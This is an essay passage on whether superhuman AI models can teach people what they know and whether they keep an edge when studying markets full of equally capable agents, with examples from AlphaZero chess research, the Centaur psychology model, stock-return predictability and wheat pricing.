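If a machine understood an economy better than any economist, people might want to learn what it understood as well as use its forecasts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and her colleagues tested whether people can learn from a machine in this way in chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero had learnt chess by playing against itself, so it may have found ideas that no human had. Schut and her colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it seemed to be missing from human games and another network that hadn't learnt it could do so from examples.

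The researchers then gave positions that illustrated these patterns to four of the world's best grandmasters. The players first chose their own moves, then studied what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. With only four players, it is hard to rule out that practice helped, and the researchers had already discarded any patterns that another network couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that people who are among the best prepared to follow a superhuman player can learn some of what it knows, but it doesn't show how much.

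Centaur provides an example from psychology. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. One explanation, generated by a language model, was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the original researchers' theories but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people had often followed a reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, which was still short and fitted about as well as Centaur. A model that explains nothing can therefore still help people find where their own explanations fail. But there may be no such short rule for a recession,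 in which case economists would have to trust the model's forecasts without being able to explain them.

### When the investigators join in

Unlike chess, a market can change when traders learn how it works. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 patterns that researchers had found in share prices. Trading on a pattern would have earned 26 per cent less after the period the researchers had studied, and 58 per cent less after publication. Flukes in the original data can explain the first fall. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further fall to investors who read the research and traded on it.

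A more capable investigator's advantage in understanding a society may be temporary. Suppose a machine understands a market far better than any human trader. Its forecasts are valuable, so its owners will be tempted to trade on them, and their competitors will want similar machines. Once those machines are trading, the market has components as capable as the investigator. If the parity claim was true of human economists, it is now true of the machine. A better machine would start the process again.

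For example, a machine may work out that a poor harvest will raise the price of wheat from £100 to £120 a tonne. If no one else has, it can predict the rise and profit from it. If ten rivals have reached the same conclusion, they will bid the price up to £120 at once. The next price change will then depend on things that none of them knows yet, including what the others are about to find out. As in the guessing game, reasoning one step further than the others helps only until they do the same.

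*Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest rates about as well as the market did, partly by consulting market prices. If most traders were systems of this kind, the prices each one consulted would themselves depend partly on how the others had responded to market prices.

AI progress may be another case where forecasters have trouble predicting their equals. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of maths problems, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. But human forecasters made the same mistake as AI forecasters, and some experts doubt that AI progress is a special problem for forecasters, so this is weak evidence that they erred because they were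 predicting their equals.

The argument is weaker than it first appears. In the example, competition made the price of wheat unpredictable even though every machine could have understood the others. Equally capable investigators may also have different information, as when one bank can see customer payments that another can't. And if Lewis and Richardson were right that whoever can calculate more wins, even a small lead in computing power may be enough to keep an advantage.

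The new investigators also face agents as capable as themselves only in systems that such agents have a reason to join. Machines that trade wheat may make its price harder to predict, but they have little reason to affect how many children the Dutch have. An investigator that forecast births and kept its forecasts private could go on studying the same people as before, even if many equally capable machines were active elsewhere.
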